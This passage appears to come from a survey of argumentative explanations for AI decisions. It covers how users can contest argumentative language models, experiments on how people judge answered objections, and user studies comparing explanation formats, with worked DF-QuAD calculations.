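Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting a model's output, the reasoning that led to it and the model as a whole. They point out that word scores for a text classifier are unsuitable for contesting the reasoning or the model, because they show which words mattered but not how the classifier used them. Deep Argumentative Explanations reveal more of the reasoning, but deleting an argument from the graph doesn't change the network. Changing the network requires a separate method, such as one Leofante and colleagues describe in which users switch off individual neurons and then retrain the classifier to work without them.

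In an argumentative language model, by contrast, changing the graph changes the calculation that produces the verdict. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for making such changes.

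Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument for the claim or raising the base score of an existing one can't lower the claim's strength. Likewise, adding an argument against the claim or raising the base score of an existing one can't increase its strength. There is no such guarantee when someone tries to correct a chatbot by writing another prompt.

The guarantee applies only to graphs in which each argument has a single path to the claim, which excludes cases like the review that called the student residence lively. Even in those graphs, a change may have no effect. Under DF-QuAD, refuting one of two objections of strength 1 changes nothing, as with the residence that was both full and closed. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies a stricter version, in which the claim's strength must change unless it has already reached an extreme.

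Suppose a historian is sure that the Kepler claim is false and raises the attacking argument's score from 0.70 to 1. The claim's strength becomes 0.7 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.595, so the verdict is still "true". Adding more objections to the claim doesn't help, because the combined attack can't exceed 1. To change the verdict, the historian has to attack the supporting argument, for example by pointing out that controversial books are not necessarily banned. If this objection has a strength of 0.6, the support falls from 0.85 to 0.34. With the original attack of 0.70, the claim's strength falls to 0.7 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.448, and the verdict changes to "false".

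The historian can therefore win, but only by objecting in the right place, which strength change explanations could help find. The historian could also lower the claim's own base score of 0.7, but the system gives no reasons for that number, so the historian has nothing to rebut.

Editable scores let users make the corrections that Leofante and colleagues call for, but the system has no way to check whether a correction is justified. If the user who lowered the attack from 0.9 to 0.5 had been mistaken about the fallacy, the same change would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

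This matters more when one correction affects many people. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* describes a medical system in which people can edit a general framework that applies to all patients. In one case, the system gave too much weight to a radiotherapy dose of 60 gray for an elderly patient. Two arguments attacked this dose on the correct grounds that 40 gray is usually more appropriate for the elderly, but four supporting arguments about patients in good general condition outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the attackers' base scores and lowered the supporters' until the strength of the 60-gray option fell just below 0.5. This corrected the recommendation, but a doctor would want to know why age should outweigh good general condition before applying the new scores to the next patient, and the scores don't show that.

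It is also unclear whether people would use these powers well. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time, while their own initial answers were right 55% of the time. Those who saw the model's arguments gave less accurate final probabilities than those who didn't, with an average squared error of 0.376 compared with 0.329. That experiment didn't involve argumentation frameworks, and Freedman and colleagues still listed human tests of contestability as future work in 2026.

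## Experiments on how people judge and explain arguments

People can check or contest a framework's outcome only if its rules make some sense to them. Fan and Toni's lists of defenders rely on the rule that an answered objection no longer counts, whereas under DF-QuAD it can still weaken an argument. Since 2010, psychologists and computer scientists have tested such rules on people, mostly with graphs no larger than the accommodation framework.

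### What an answered objection still costs

The simplest graph for comparing these rules has three arguments: a claim, an objection to it and a reply to the objection. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) wrote six sets of arguments with this structure. In one set, the claim is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The objection is that the battery was changed today, so it works. The reply is that the garage was closed today, so nobody can have changed the battery.

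The researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. The participants rated the conclusion of the claim from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) at three stages:

| Arguments shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claim | 5.9 |
| Claim and objection | 4.0 |
| Claim, objection and reply | 5.2 |

The reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost to the objection, or 63%. Both the recovery and the remaining shortfall were statistically significant.

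DF-QuAD can represent a partial recovery, which Dung's semantics can't. If the claim, objection and reply have base scores p, q and r, the claim's strength is p × (1 − q) with only the objection and p × (1 − q × (1 − r)) with the reply added. The objection lowers the claim's strength by p × q and the reply restores p × q × r, so the fraction recovered is r, the strength of the reply. A reply of strength 0.63 would reproduce the result.

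This isn't much of a success for DF-QuAD, since some value of r fits any recovery from 0% to 100%. Another part of the experiment also fits badly. A separate group of 18 people rated the conclusions of the objections at 5.1 on average without the replies and 4.1 with them. If we convert the 1 to 7 scale to 0 to 1, the replies weakened the objections by 24%, so under DF-QuAD the claims should have recovered only 24% of their loss. The conversion is crude, but the gap between this figure and the observed recovery is large.

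The averages could also come from people who don't think in degrees. If 63% of the answers had returned to 5.9 and the rest had stayed at 4.0, the average would still have been 5.2. Partial recovery is therefore evidence that people don't always judge a defended argument to be completely restored. It is compatible with graded strengths, but it doesn't show that any individual reasons with them.

The middle rating, 4, means "as false as true", so the objection made people unsure whether the car would halt, not confident that it wouldn't. They were right to be unsure, because a car with a good battery can break down for other reasons. Rejecting an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, and an explanation of a rejection should make this clear. Otherwise, someone who learns that the argument for fraud has failed could easily conclude that the web shop is honest.

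### Why the recovery is incomplete

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 130 volunteers for each of three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 309 who finished. The first experiment repeated the Dubai procedure with its six sets of arguments and two new ones. The average rating fell from 5.61 for the claim alone to 5.21 after the objection and reply, a smaller drop than in Dubai but again a significant one.

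Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that participants can think of many objections to a claim but ignore them for the sake of the experiment. When the experimenter raises an objection, some participants stop holding back their own. The other two experiments tested versions of this idea:

- One group saw all three arguments at once, so that no objection came as a surprise. Their average rating was 5.12, which was not significantly different from 5.21.
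- Another group first read general rules, such as that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. This should have made them think of objections from the start and so lowered their first rating. Instead, their ratings were higher both before the objection and after the reply, and the drop remained.

Neither result supports the suggested explanation. Other causes are possible. For example, people may give more weight to what they hear first, and the claim always came first.

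Like someone reading a dispute tree, the group that saw everything at once had the objections and replies laid out together. They were less convinced than people who had seen only the claim. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that software that argues with people may do better to avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer. This advice makes sense when the goal is to persuade, but it is risky for explanations, because leaving the questions about the hotels out of {A, E} may make the student more confident in the residence while giving them less to contest.

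Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also raise the more basic problem that participants may not have had the experimenters' graph in mind. The objection in the car example concludes that the battery works, and the claim starts from the premise that it doesn't. The experimenters drew one arrow, from the objection to the claim. But the two statements contradict each other, so a participant could reasonably think the claim's premise also attacks the objection. The same is true of the objection and the reply. With these extra arrows, the claim is only credulously accepted under preferred semantics, and a participant who still has doubts about it is following Dung's rules. In a 2018 experiment by Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume, some participants did read the examples this way.

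In most experiments on how people judge arguments, researchers translate a text into a graph, but participants judge the text itself. Any mismatch between their judgments and the results of the semantics could therefore come from the translation rather than from the semantics. Participants may also add their own beliefs, such as that some people change their car batteries at home.

### Which semantics comes closest to people's verdicts?

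Rahwan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 47 people, some of whom saw two replies that contradicted each other. In one example, the claim is that Cody can't escape by flying because Cody doesn't fly. The objection is that Cody does fly, because Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and the other is that Cody is a cat.

The graph has the same shape as the larger Nixon diamond, so the grounded extension is empty but the claim belongs to both preferred extensions. Confidence in the claim recovered about as much as it did with a single reply, which Rahwan and colleagues count in favour of preferred semantics. The result also fits DF-QuAD, which, with every base score at 0.5, gives the claim a score of 0.375 with one reply and 0.389 with two contradictory ones. However, an experiment with 47 people could easily miss a modest difference between the groups.

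A different test uses three replies that attack each other in a circle and all attack the objection. Preferred semantics accepts no argument here, because no reply can be defended without contradicting another. CF2 semantics drops the requirement of self-defence. It works through the graph in the direction of the attacks, and in each loop it accepts a conflict-free set to which no more of the loop's arguments can be added without conflict. Here it accepts one of the three replies, and any of them defeats the objection, so the claim is accepted.

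Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, used this graph and the two from Dubai. They asked 130 young adults to draw the attacks themselves before judging the arguments, which partly answers the worry about different readings. The attacks participants drew agreed with the theoretical predictions, and some less familiar semantics matched their judgements better than the best-known ones.

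If people do accept the claim in the three-way circle, Fan and Toni's method can't explain their verdict, because no admissible set contains the claim. DF-QuAD fits the verdict better. With every base score at 0.5, it gives the claim the highest score, 0.426, compared with 0.333 for each reply and 0.148 for the objection.

*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used larger graphs. Its twelve frameworks had three to eight arguments each, 60 in total, and were about buried treasure on an imaginary island. Islanders name places to dig and accuse each other of being untrustworthy, and each accusation is an attack. The invented setting made it hard for participants to use outside knowledge. Each of the 61 undergraduates judged six of the frameworks and also saw a drawing of each graph. They marked every argument "accept", "undecided"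 or "reject", discussed it in groups of about three, and then gave their own final answer.

The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted the final answers. A guess would be right 33% of the time.

| Participants | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| The 49 whose answers were mostly consistent with each other | 83% | 75% | 82% |
| The 27 of those 49 who departed from grounded semantics | 73% | 74% | 80% |

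Grounded and CF2 semantics were the best predictors overall, with no significant difference between them. Three other semantics in the study did no better than CF2 in any of these groups.

The result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because that semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A participant who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume think that many participants chose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. The last row, by contrast, was bound to make grounded semantics look worse, because it includes only participants who gave at least one consistent answer that differed from the grounded prediction. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is more informative, because the researchers didn't select participants for disagreeing with preferred semantics.

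### Do people rank arguments as gradual semantics do?

Researchers often justify a gradual semantics by the principles it satisfies. Void precedence requires an argument without attackers to be stronger than any attacked argument. Anonymity requires the ranking to depend only on the graph, not on what the arguments are about.

In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested these and two other principles on 98 master's students in Belgrade (the abstract gives 96). All the students read short sets of arguments and rated each argument from "very weak" to "very strong". A randomly chosen group of 57 also saw the graphs.

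In one task, two historians disagree about whether a painter's only wife was Serbian or Polish, and both contradict a man who says the painter had several wives. In another, two detectives disagree about whether Carla killed someone with a pistol or a knife, and both contradict her son, who says she is innocent. The two graphs are the same, so anonymity requires the same ranking in both tasks. Across five such pairs of tasks, 7% to 49% of the students without graphs ranked the arguments the same way both times, compared with 49% to 74% of those with graphs.

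The students without graphs may still have reasoned well. Someone who trusts both historians equally but thinks a pistol more likely than a knife violates anonymity, yet in a QBAF that person would give the two detectives different base scores. The graph may have helped students reason, or it may have shown them which differences the experimenters wanted them to ignore. The benefit also varied among students, since those who did better on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer complied more with some principles, but only if they had seen the graphs.

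A larger follow-up by Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, found no such benefit from graphs. Its 1,048 participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, each rated one set of three arguments from 1 to 5. Some read a neutral example:

- Claim: it won't rain today.
- Objection: there are clouds everywhere, so it will.
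- Reply: those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

The rest read an example about whether natural water is healthier than water from a laboratory, which the researchers chose to trigger a bias towards natural things. Some participants in each group also saw the graph.

To comply with reinstatement, a participant had to rate the claim above the objection and rate the reply at least as high as the claim. This allows for both Dung's semantics, which accepts the claim and the reply equally, and gradual semantics that rank the reply higher. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants complied, depending on the group. This was no better than chance, since 20 of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, or 16%, satisfy the condition. Compliance with void precedence was higher, at 44.4% to 69.8%, compared with 24% for random ratings. The example about water reduced compliance with void precedence,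 mainly because people rated the objection that natural things are healthier more highly. The graph had no significant effect on compliance with either principle.

This result can be reconciled with the one from Dubai, where the reply clearly helped the claim, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rahwan and colleagues compared confidence in the same claim before and after the reply. Petrović and colleagues compared the claim with the objection, and a claim can gain from a reply but still look weaker than the objection. Their claim about rain also gives no reason, while the objection points to the clouds. If the claim has a base score of 0.3 and the objection and the reply each have 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the objection a final strength of 0.25 and the claim 0.225. By the study's definition, this is a failure of reinstatement, but it follows from an ordinary calculation with a weak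 claim.

In *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026) again found that graphs improve compliance with some principles, but graphs didn't help with reinstatement. A short tutorial on argumentation helped with several principles, as did asking people who had no graph to draw one. Because of the results on reinstatement, they suspect that participants understand defence very differently from researchers.

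If they are right, this matters more for explanations than the missing 37% in Dubai. A list of defenders works as an explanation only if the reader sees how an attack on an objection helps the original claim. Other readers may need a short introduction to the rules first.

### Which arguments do people choose as an explanation?

Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024), in *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, asked people to explain an argument, whereas all the experiments above asked people to judge arguments. Participants saw an argumentation framework and selected some of its arguments to explain another. The researchers then compared these selections with the explanations that follow from two formal definitions.

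One definition was related admissibility, Fan and Toni's requirement that every member of an admissible set defend the topic argument, directly or through a chain. The other, directly related admissibility, concerns direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the topic argument. The two definitions give the same result in the accommodation framework because D, E and F are all direct defenders of A. They differ on J, the reply that the half-price offer at the Ritz has expired. J defends A only through E, so it can appear in a related explanation of A but is not a direct defender.

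The researchers concluded that both definitions are cognitively plausible, so the experiment supports leaving out unconnected remarks such as G, the remark about public transport. It doesn't settle whether an explanation should include arguments like J.

In an earlier master's thesis, *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) collected explanations from 127 people and found that they preferred small ones made up of direct defenders. For the residence, this suggests that people would favour {A, E} over the full list. The finding is some of the best evidence for the field's interest in minimal explanations, but Scheffers cautions that the task's difficulty may have affected the results. People who find a graph hard to follow may pick the nearest one or two arguments just to finish.

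The preference also comes from people who had the whole framework in front of them. They could leave out the objections because they already knew them, but a loan applicant who receives only the short version does not know them. People may therefore choose to give different explanations from the ones they would want to receive.

The task does not test attribution scores either. Participants could select E, but they could not indicate that E adds 0.102 to the strength of A. A comparable test for quantitative explanations would ask people to divide credit among the arguments, then check whether their numbers were closest to removal, gradient or Shapley scores. The thesis also leaves explanations of rejected arguments to future work.

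### Should a framework follow people's judgement?

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues argue that even if a perfect experiment showed that people always give a claim less credit after an objection to it has been raised and answered, it wouldn't follow that a semantics should do the same. Formal semantics are meant to model how people ought to reason, and people often reason badly. For example, people are poor at judging probabilities, but we don't conclude that probability theory needs correcting.

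They direct this criticism at researchers who cite the Dubai experiment in support of void precedence. Void precedence compares different arguments, but the experiment only compared the same claim before and after an attack. At best, it supports the narrower principle that the same argument is better off without an attacker. Apart from appeals to experiments, the only defence of void precedence they found was that it is "natural".

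They still see a role for experiments. A theory of good reasoning should use concepts that people find natural, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Evidence that people judge arguments by degrees is therefore a reason to develop gradual semantics, but we can't use it to choose between DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy semantics. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* puts more weight on human practice, on the grounds that AI has to take account of how people argue to interact with them meaningfully.

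The two positions are easier to reconcile for explanations than for semantics. A bank may have good reasons to use grounded semantics whatever its customers think of it, and to explain its decisions faithfully it must then report that an answered objection has no weight. But the experiments suggest that many customers will feel that the objection still has some weight. Listing only the defenders doesn't address that feeling, so the bank would also need to tell customers that its system treats an answered objection as if nobody had raised it.

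## Experiments on whether argumentative explanations help users

Telling bank customers how a system treats answered objections might not help them, even if it sounds sensible. In the experiments above, people judged or selected arguments. Researchers have also given people finished explanations and asked them to rate their quality. Less often, they have tested what people learned or decided after reading them.

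### Explaining a diagnosis to doctors

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, recruited eight physicians from two German hospitals. The physicians read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. The three conditions are hard to tell apart because patients have often recovered by the time a doctor sees them, and no single symptom is enough for a diagnosis.

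For each patient, the physicians gave a diagnosis and explained it in their own words. They then rated three explanations that the researchers had generated from a statistical model linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The table paraphrases the explanations for a patient who had fainted.

| Kind of argument | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Two findings that LIME scored as important to the model's prediction | The episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down helps, so this is very probably a faint. |
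| Counterfactual | Changes that would have led to each of the other diagnoses | An epileptic seizure would be likelier if the EEG showed signs of epilepsy and the episodes also began in other positions. A psychogenic seizure would be likelier if there were clear triggers and the episodes fluctuated. |
| Exclusion | Findings that count against each of the other diagnoses | There are no clear triggers and no signs of epilepsy on the EEG, so an epileptic seizure is unlikely. There is no psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement, so a psychogenic seizure is unlikely. |

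The physicians found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and, by a wider margin, the most plausible. They found all three kinds at least moderately comprehensible, but considered even the attribution arguments only moderately complete. In most cases, they would not have used any of the three to explain the case to a colleague.

The design gave the attribution arguments an advantage. They contain two findings, while the other arguments contain two for each alternative diagnosis and so are about twice as long. If LIME picked a finding that the medical experts hadn't marked as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers also replaced it with a less important one that the experts had marked. This makes an explanation more plausible to a doctor but less faithful, because it may leave out the finding that influenced the model most.

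The low ratings for exclusion arguments are surprising, because the physicians often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations. In interviews afterwards, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations or how certain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every patient, whether the case was simple or ambiguous. The example in the table suggests that some physicians may also have thought a premise was false, and so would not have repeated the argument to a colleague. The premise of its exclusion argument is that there were no clear triggers, but one physician listed triggers among the reasons for diagnosing a faint.

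We can't tell from this study whether the explanations would improve diagnoses, because the physicians made their diagnoses before seeing the explanations. They also needed little help, since all eight chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

### How much this says about formal frameworks

Liedeker and colleagues produced the explanations in this study by filling in templates modelled on the philosopher Douglas Walton's argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning. They did not use a formal argumentation framework, so they had no graph of attacks and no semantics to determine which arguments to accept. Their results therefore can't show whether people benefit from an explanation that answers every objection, as Fan and Toni's explanations do.

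The results are more relevant to how an explanation reads, because a framework could produce similar sentences. "Choose the residence because neither hotel is cheap" is an exclusion argument, which rules out the alternatives without mentioning that the residence itself is cheap and quiet. The physicians' own explanations most often gave a positive reason, that the case was typical of the diagnosis. A reader who expects such a reason may find a list of defenders incomplete, even if it answers every objection.

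The physicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was, but they couldn't work out how often the system makes mistakes from quantitative explanations such as final strengths and removal scores. A final strength of 0.383 isn't the probability that a recommendation is right, and a removal score of 0.102 only describes an argument's effect within the framework.

### Questioning a home robot

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, used a formal system. In it, an argument is a consistent set of premises that logically implies a conclusion, and every premise is needed to imply it. Two arguments conflict if their premises can't all be true. A user starts a dialogue by asking about a decision, and the system replies with an argument. The user can then question its premises or object to it until they run out of questions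 and objections. The system doesn't use a semantics to determine who is right, because the goal is for the user to understand the system's reasoning, even if they still disagree.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends successfully, meaning that a user who adopts the system's arguments could derive the decision from them. Real people may not take in everything they hear, so the researchers also ran an experiment, which 97 people completed. Participants read about a cleaning robot called Roomie and asked why it was disconnected from the internet. One group got a single explanation, which a program had tailored to their assumed knowledge. The other group could continue by choosing from four prepared questions and could stop at any time. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test and rated their satisfaction.

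| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group did significantly better on both measures, but a comprehension score of 0.30 is suspiciously low, since each test question had four options and random guessing would average 1. One question asked why a light next to the internet port was flashing. The correct answer was that the battery was low, but someone who hadn't learned this could easily choose the option that the port was in use. The single explanation apparently left out much of what the test covered, so the experiment may only show that people know more when they receive more information. A fairer baseline would have put all of Roomie's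 answers into one text.

People who asked more than one question understood far more than those who asked only one. The extra information probably helped here too, but participants chose how long to continue, and more careful people may both ask more questions and do better on tests. To measure the effect of a longer dialogue, the researchers would have had to assign its length at random.

Satisfaction varied much less than comprehension. The group with the single explanation got almost everything wrong, yet its average satisfaction was near the middle of the scale. This is especially surprising because one of the three statements used to measure satisfaction was that the participant had understood all the issues with Roomie.

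### Disagreeing with a film recommendation

In *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations from a framework with attacks, supports and strengths. Their system uses a film's actors, director and genres to predict how a user would rate it. It predicts the user's opinion of these from films that the user or similar users have rated. An actor the user seems to like supports the film, and a genre they seem to dislike attacks it. The predicted ratings are the arguments' strengths.

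The system can explain a recommendation in three ways:

- A table lists up to three of the strongest supporters with their ratings. For *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, it might give Audrey Hepburn five stars and drama three.
- A text follows one chain of reasons: the user would like the film for its actors, because they seem to like Audrey Hepburn, because they liked *My Fair Lady*.
- A conversation reveals the same chain step by step as the user asks for reasons.

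The researchers asked 75 people to rate films and then showed them predictions of what else they would like or dislike. Anyone who disagreed with a prediction saw two of the three kinds of explanation for it, and the analysis covered these 51 people. Before and after seeing their first explanation, they chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. Significantly more people chose the correct description afterwards, with no clear difference between the three kinds of explanation. But they didn't feel that they understood the system any better.

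The text and the conversation contained the same information, so comparing them is a better test of dialogue than the Roomie experiment. Dialogue showed no advantage in understanding, but only ten people saw the conversation first. The study could easily have missed an advantage. People tended to prefer the text, and some commented that they wanted all the information at once. But preferences may depend on the design. In the hotel experiment from *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), people rated more interactive explanations higher for quality and effectiveness, and trusted the system more.

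Trust in the film recommendations also rose significantly after the explanation, even though each explanation was for a prediction the user had just rejected. This may be reasonable, because the explanations let users correct the system, for example by changing the rating of an actor, and Rago and colleagues prove that such corrections move related predictions in the intended direction. But we shouldn't assume that extra trust is justified when it comes just after people have caught a system making a mistake.

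### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

None of these three studies measured whether people made better decisions or relied on the system only when it was right. The police experiments on trust and the ratings comparing argumentative explanations with LIME and SHAP didn't measure this either. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing whether people could recognise faulty reasoning.

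In one experiment, 204 participants solved 15 puzzles. Some groups solved verbal puzzles and others solved visual ones. After giving an initial answer, participants saw a language model's reasoning and could change their answer. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Some participants saw the reasoning as a graph of premises and conclusions, linked by supports and objections, while others read the same content as text. The graphs resemble argumentation frameworks, but no semantics was used to compute an outcome from them. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text.

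| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong reasoning | 14 percentage points less often | no significant difference |
| Finding the right answer despite wrong reasoning | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejecting correct reasoning | no significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | lower | higher |

For each type of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. With verbal puzzles, the graph made errors easier to spot, though the benefit appeared only on hard questions. People also found the graph more demanding, and seeing the errors made some of them distrust the AI. With visual puzzles, people found the graphs more engaging and helpful, and spent an average of 28 seconds per puzzle instead of 37. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs gave people a sense of understanding that replaced checking.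 That may partly explain why the graphs helped less, but people also rejected correct reasoning more often, which they wouldn't have done if the graphs had simply been too convincing. The graphs probably also made it harder to compare the reasoning with the images.

Satisfaction ratings can be a poor basis for choosing explanations. Developers who relied on them here would have chosen the less useful format for both types of puzzle.

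People can act on explanations without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. In two earlier experiments reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but were little use for judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already work out. Explanations probably added little for the German physicians too, since they could diagnose most of the patients without help.

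Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, call for evaluations of whether argumentative systems save time, whether people and AI make fewer errors together than alone, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes. The last question is essential for contestability. An explanation can be clear and pleasant to read without helping anyone find the faulty argument.

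### Do reasons help more than numbers?

No published experiment appears to have directly compared a qualitative and a quantitative explanation of the same argumentation framework. The closest is the film study, which compared a table showing star ratings with a text giving only reasons. People slightly preferred the table, but it also covered several aspects of a film, while the text traced the reasons for one aspect further back. They may therefore have preferred the table for its breadth rather than its numbers. The stars also show how strong each supporter is, not how much it contributes to the recommendation, so the comparison doesn't test attribution scores.

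In a hotel study, Hernandez-Bocanegra and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred explanations that gave percentages of other guests' opinions to ones that only summarised those opinions briefly. This suggests that people can find numbers useful when the meaning is obvious. "80% of guests liked the breakfast" is easier to interpret than a Shapley score of 0.071.

An experiment comparing qualitative and quantitative explanations would also have to control for format. If one group reads a list of defenders and another sees a bar chart of attribution scores, any difference between the groups could come from the chart rather than the scores. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public and medical students explanations of predicted cancer risk. Participants said they understood and trusted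 a simpler scoring method more than SHAP, but when the researchers took format into account, only the text version of the simpler method outperformed the SHAP charts.

Averages may also hide differences between people. *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler, 2018) found that argumentative explanations increased satisfaction, but apparently only among people who tend to decide intuitively. In the verbal puzzles in *Graphionale*, the graphs seemed to reduce reliance on wrong reasoning mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. The explanations that satisfy intuitive readers may therefore differ from those that help analytical readers find errors.

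In a fair test using the student residence example, all participants could read a short text about the same arguments, D, E and F. One version would state which objections these arguments answer, and the other how much each adds to the strength of A. Participants could then predict what would happen to the recommendation if the Ritz halved its prices, and say which argument they would challenge to change the recommendation. Some should get a framework with a deliberate mistake, such as a false claim about noise at the John Howard, to test whether the explanation helps them find it.

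## Qualitative and quantitative explanations compared on the same framework

Without an experiment comparing qualitative and quantitative explanations, we can still compare them by calculation. The table covers A, the case for the student residence, under DF-QuAD. It lists the scores with every base score at 0.5, as before, and then with every base score at 1.

| Argument | Role in the sets of defenders | Removal, base 0.5 | Shapley, base 0.5 | Removal, base 1 | Shapley, base 1 |
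|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | enough alone | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.300 |
| D and F, each | enough together | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.133 |
| B and C, each | not included | −0.055 | −0.130 | 0 | −0.283 |
| G | not included | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column never changes, because Dung's semantics ignores base scores.

### Accepted, but weaker than before

The grounded extension contains A, but with base scores of 0.5, A's strength falls to 0.383. These results are consistent. {A, E} explains why the objections to the residence fail, while the Shapley scores explain why A lost 0.117. B and C cause the loss, so they get the largest scores, but neither is in {A, E}. A student given both explanations without being told what each one explains could reasonably be confused.

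The conflict disappears if A's score is compared with those of its attackers instead of with its own base score. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) calls an argument well-defended if a gradual valuation ranks it above its direct attackers. A is well-defended because it scores 0.383 and its attackers score 0.125 each. D, E, F and G are well-defended because they have no attackers, while B and C are not well-defended. The well-defended arguments are therefore the same as those in the grounded extension.

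The match is partly luck. If A started at 0.1 and everything else stayed at 0.5, A would end at 0.077, below B and C. The grounded extension would still contain A, but A would no longer be well-defended.

### When no single reason is needed

With every base score at 1, A ends at 1, in line with the grounded extension, and all removal scores and gradients are 0. Removing B or C changes nothing because their strength is already 0. D, E and F also score 0, although A would fall to 0 if all three were removed. If only E is removed, D still defeats B and F still defeats C. If only D or only F is removed, E still defeats both B and C.

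This is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Removal scores test for necessity by checking whether the outcome would have been different without one particular thing, which lawyers call the but-for test. The explanations {A, E} and {A, D, F} are based on sufficiency, so they still include the defenders when none of them is necessary. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) gives an example with the same pattern, in which an argument has two separate defences and neither is necessary.

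The zeros are correct, but they are dangerous to act on. A student who sees that D and E both contribute 0 might leave both out of a letter to the housing office. The question about the John Howard would then have no answer, and A would fall from 1 to 0. If the student left out only D, E's removal score would rise from 0 to 1.

The two existence principles from Kampik and colleagues don't rule this out. Contribution existence doesn't apply because A starts and ends at 1, and the second principle is satisfied because a column of zeros adds up to the required total of 0.

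Scoring sets of arguments works much better. Removing D and E together gives a score of 1, as does removing E and F, while removing D and F gives 0. A reader can recover the qualitative explanation from these scores. Any sufficient set of defenders must include at least one of D and E and at least one of E and F, and the only minimal sets that do this are {E} and {D, F}. Naudot and colleagues also show that, when a topic's strength has changed, some set always has a nonzero removal score. The drawback is that someone has to choose which of the many sets to score.

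Computing Shapley scores doesn't require anyone to pick the sets. At base scores of 1, every strength in this graph is 0 or 1, so an argument's Shapley score is the share of orders in which adding it switches A on or off. E switches A on in 36 of the 120 orders, those in which an objection is unanswered when E is added. D and F each switch A on in 16 orders, and B and C each switch it off in 34.

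These scores show that the defenders matter, which the removal scores do not, but they don't show how the defenders combine. A reader can't infer from 0.300, 0.133 and 0.133 that E is enough alone and that D is not. The scores of D and F add up to 0.267, slightly less than E's 0.300, even though the pair is just as good as E for getting A accepted.

### Two arguments that attack each other

In the Nixon diamond, each of the two arguments has its own preferred extension and is its own explanation. DF-QuAD has to compute their strengths in repeated rounds. With base scores of 0.5, both strengths fall to 0.25, rise to 0.375, fall to 0.3125 and eventually settle at 1/3. With base scores of 1, both fall to 0. Neither argument then has an effective attacker, so both strengths return to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

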